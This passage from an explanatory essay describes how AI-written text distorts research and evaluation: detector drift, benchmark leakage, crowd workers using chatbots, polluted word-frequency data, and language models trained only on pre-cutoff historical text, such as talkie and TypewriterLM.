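Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, avoided this problem by treating 2010 as the year chatbots arrived. They trained a detector on scientific abstracts from that year and AI rewrites of them, then tested it on human abstracts from each year up to 2020. The detector wrongly flagged 14.1 percent of human sentences from 2010 as AI-written, and 26.6 percent of those from 2020. A common method for estimating the share of AI-written text in a collection attributed 2.3 percent of the 2010 sentences and 15.1 percent of the 2020 sentences to AI, though people had written practically all of them.

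Suppose a detector wrongly flagged 1 percent of human-written essays in 2021 and now flags 3 percent. A university that relied on the 2021 rate would expect 100 false alarms from 10,000 human-written essays but get 300. Researchers who used that rate to correct their estimates would subtract too few false alarms and overstate how much text AI wrote.

Ren and colleagues also tried a detector that adapts to current writing. They gave it known AI text and an unlabeled mixture of human and AI text from the year they wanted to test. It could learn what current human writing looks like from the difference between the two. It recognized about 90 percent of human sentences from both 2010 and 2020, although it was worse at catching AI text.

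Estimates of current AI use depend on the detection method. When Ren and colleagues trained ordinary detectors on abstracts from 2020 and applied them to abstracts from 2023 and 2025, the estimated rise in AI use was more than three times as large as the adaptive method's estimate. Pangram's estimate was close to the adaptive one, so a large, well-trained commercial detector may still work despite the drift. According to Ren and colleagues, the only known way to get reliable new examples of human writing is to pay people to write them, and paid writing also differs from what people write for other reasons.

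### Scoring predictions on held-out text

Another kind of test measures the average penalty L on held-out text, which the developer kept out of training. If a share p of the test text is AI-written, then

L = (1 − p) × L(human text) + p × L(AI text)

Models usually find AI text easier to predict, so adding it to a test lowers the penalty and makes a model look better at predicting human writing than it is. It can also rank the wrong model first, because a model trained on a lot of chatbot output will do especially well on the AI-written part. The invented numbers below show how this can happen. The last two columns use Visokay and colleagues' estimates of the share of pages with AI text on .gov sites and on the web as a whole.

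| | Human text | AI text | 6% AI text | 24% AI text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.94 | 2.76 |
| Model B | 3.05 | 1.70 | 2.97 | 2.73 |

Model A predicts human writing better than Model B, but Model B gets the lower penalty once AI text makes up more than about 14 percent of the test. A test with a little AI text can therefore still rank the models correctly if they differ clearly, and a tester can keep the share low by choosing which sites to take text from.

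Testing a model on public text from 2019 avoids AI text, but the model may have memorized some of the passages, which also distorts the results. Developers can try to keep a public article out of training, but they have to find every copy and long quotation of it, and outsiders can't check whether they succeeded. A collection of letters from 2018 that was never online would avoid both problems, but it would test how well a model predicts the language of 2018, which is a disadvantage if the aim is to predict how people write now.

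### Questions the model has already seen

Most well-known AI tests consist of questions with correct answers. Test leakage occurs when those questions or answers get into a model's training data, so the model can score well by remembering them. *SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) cites a study in which researchers wrote new mathematics questions to match an old test and found that accuracy was up to eight percentage points lower on the new ones. Developers often look for leaks by searching the training data for word sequences from the test. *SHELF* cites another study in which this kind of search failed to detect that a model had been trained on reworded test questions.

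Writing questions after the developer has finished collecting training data is more reliable. Old text doesn't help with this, and for many subjects it doesn't matter who writes the questions. A new algebra problem with a correct answer is a fair test of algebra even if a model wrote it.

Who wrote the text matters more when a test measures how well a model understands text. Bommarito reports that Gill and colleagues had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension tests. The new questions followed the rules for writing such tests but were easier for models than the human-written originals. Tests of search systems can have a similar bias, because many AI search systems rank machine-written text above equivalent human-written text.

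Bommarito's own test consists of 62,899 documents that 25 language models wrote to order, with labels such as subject, genre and audience. All were written in November 2025 or later, after the release of the text-sorting models that the test was mainly built to compare. Bommarito can generate a new set whenever newer models might have trained on this one. To check whether the machine-written documents gave realistic results, Bommarito also ran the text-sorting models on human-written passages from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly older books, and on real library records. The models ranked in a similar order, but their scores differed. A machine-written test can therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but human writing is needed to find out how well the chosen one will do in a real library.

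### Are the humans really human?

To say that an AI system is better than people at a task, researchers need a human baseline, the score that people get on the same task. They often recruit these people on crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers do short online jobs for small sums. If some workers secretly use a chatbot, the baseline measures a mixture of people and AI. Suppose people score 70 without help and a chatbot scores 90. If 40 percent of workers submit the chatbot's answers, the human baseline will be 78.

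Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, were among the first to measure this. In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the summaries came from a chatbot. The sample had only 46 summaries, so the true share could have been from 20 to 61 percent. They could do the study because some of them had run the same task before 2020, and they trained their detector on 128 human summaries from that experiment.

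Later studies found that the problem depends heavily on where researchers recruit. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in mid-2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted answers. These signs appeared for fewer than 10 percent of participants on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, and for more than 80 percent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm that the suspicious answers came from AI. When they asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they found no signs of it, but the rate was already so low that this could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste made the answers worse.

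A better site does not guarantee clean data. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that one laboratory repeatedly saw obvious AI involvement in up to 45 percent of submissions. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had paid crowd workers for written answers said they had seen AI-generated ones. The share was 60 percent among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that newer researchers miss some cases.

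Human scores recorded before 2022 don't have this problem, but they come from old tests whose questions models may have been trained on. A new test needs new human participants. Researchers can have them work in a supervised room, which costs more than an online survey but is practical for a few hundred people. Supervision is therefore a better solution than old data for human baselines.

### Counting words after 2021

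Robyn Speer's wordfreq, a database of word frequencies with data through 2021, covered more than 40 languages and drew on social media, Wikipedia, news, books and the open web. According to Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’*, Speer had always had to deal with spam, but could usually recognize it. AI-written text is harder to remove because it looks like ordinary writing.

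If AI text makes up a share p of a collection, and models use a word k times as often as people do, then the word's measured frequency is too high by a factor of

1 + p × (k − 1)

With p at 24 percent, a word that models use twice as often as people appears 24 percent more common than it is, and one they use 40 times as often appears about ten times as common, roughly the increase that Speer reports for "delve". Models use most words about as often as people do, so the counts for those words hardly change. A rough list of the most common English words from 2026 would still be useful, but the counts could easily mislead a linguist who wants to know which words are becoming fashionable among people.

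AI text was only one of Speer's reasons for stopping. *Why wordfreq will not be updated* also lists the loss of free data from Twitter (now X) and Reddit, which both restricted access in 2023. Speer did not want to do anything that could benefit generative AI, and expected people to object to large-scale text collection now that companies use it mostly to train models. Even a perfect filter for AI text would not have been enough to restart the project.

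### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers can also create an unseen test by training a model only on text from before a certain date, so that everything that happened later is new to it. An ordinary model may answer a question such as "Will this country enter a recession by the end of 2023?" from memory instead of forecasting. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the question isn't in the training data, since news stories from 2024 can reveal the answer.

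In economics, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents a series of chat models with different cutoff dates and describes the results as a conservative lower bound on how well a model can forecast without having seen the outcome. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) used such models to measure how much ordinary models remember. They gave models a date and asked about economic growth at that time, then scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen period of strong growth above a randomly chosen period of weak growth. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

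Models without access to later text could not have known the outcomes, but they still scored up to 0.64 because they had general expectations about different dates and eras. An ordinary model that scores 0.64 might therefore remember none of the outcomes, even though its score is well above 0.5. Most of the modern models scored higher than the models without later text, which is evidence that the modern models remembered which years had strong growth.

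#### Talkie and other historical models

The largest of these historical models is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) measured how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to the model. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. This shows that events after 1930 were unfamiliar to talkie, but not that it could forecast any of them.

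A more ambitious use is to test whether a model can make a discovery that it can't have read about. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Levine and colleagues suggest similar tests with later inventions such as the helicopter and the photocopier. They don't report that talkie has made any such discovery.

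Historical models had modest success in programming. After seeing a few examples of Python, a language from the 1990s, they could write some very short programs. In one case, talkie received a function that encoded a message by moving each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Models trained on the modern web did far better, but their training data included a lot of code. The historical models improved slowly as they got larger.

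Models trained on old text are also useful for checking whether ordinary tests favor modern language. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. On a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, it scored 36 percent and the modern Qwen3-4B scored 66 percent. They then rewrote some of the questions in a pre-1800 style and setting, so that cookies became biscuits baked at the hearth. TypewriterLM rose to 40 percent and Qwen3-4B fell to 54 percent. The gap shrank from 30 points to 14, so about half of it had depended on the wording and setting of the questions.

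These models are weak partly because old text is scarce and often badly scanned. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was 30 percent as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple corrections raised this to 70 percent. Newer AI transcription tools make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts.

#### How the future gets in

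Levine and colleagues' own results show that such models can still contain information from after their cutoff date, so the paper's description of them as "contamination-free by construction" is too strong. A smaller version of talkie identified Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and named laws from the New Deal. The large version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The likely causes are misdated texts and modern additions to old books.

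Luo and colleagues traced two leaks of later information into TypewriterLM, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to a cataloging problem. Libraries often list a journal under the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can appear in the catalog as a 19th-century publication. Constantin discarded every document without a clear date when building a pre-1900 model, but still could not guarantee that the rest was written before 1900.

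Teaching a model to converse can also introduce modern ideas, as AI feedback did with talkie. Luo and colleagues were stricter. They accepted a training answer only if its words, apart from common ones such as "the", appeared in a source text from before 1914.

The known leaks are small. When Luo and colleagues asked about events after each model's cutoff, no model gave a correct description and year for more than 0.1 percent of them. But TypewriterLM did so for only 6 percent of events before its cutoff, so it may fail to reproduce much of its training text. Talkie's result is better evidence, because Talkie got 34.5 percent of events right before its cutoff and almost none after. But even a tiny leak could ruin a test of discovery, since one misdated physics article might contain the answer.

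Web snapshots are easier to date than scanned books, because the crawler recorded when it saved each page. Luo and colleagues mention several series of models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024. A forecasting test only requires that no text be written after the cutoff, so for a 2024 cutoff, a 2024 snapshot is as good as one from 2019, even though chatbots wrote some of it.
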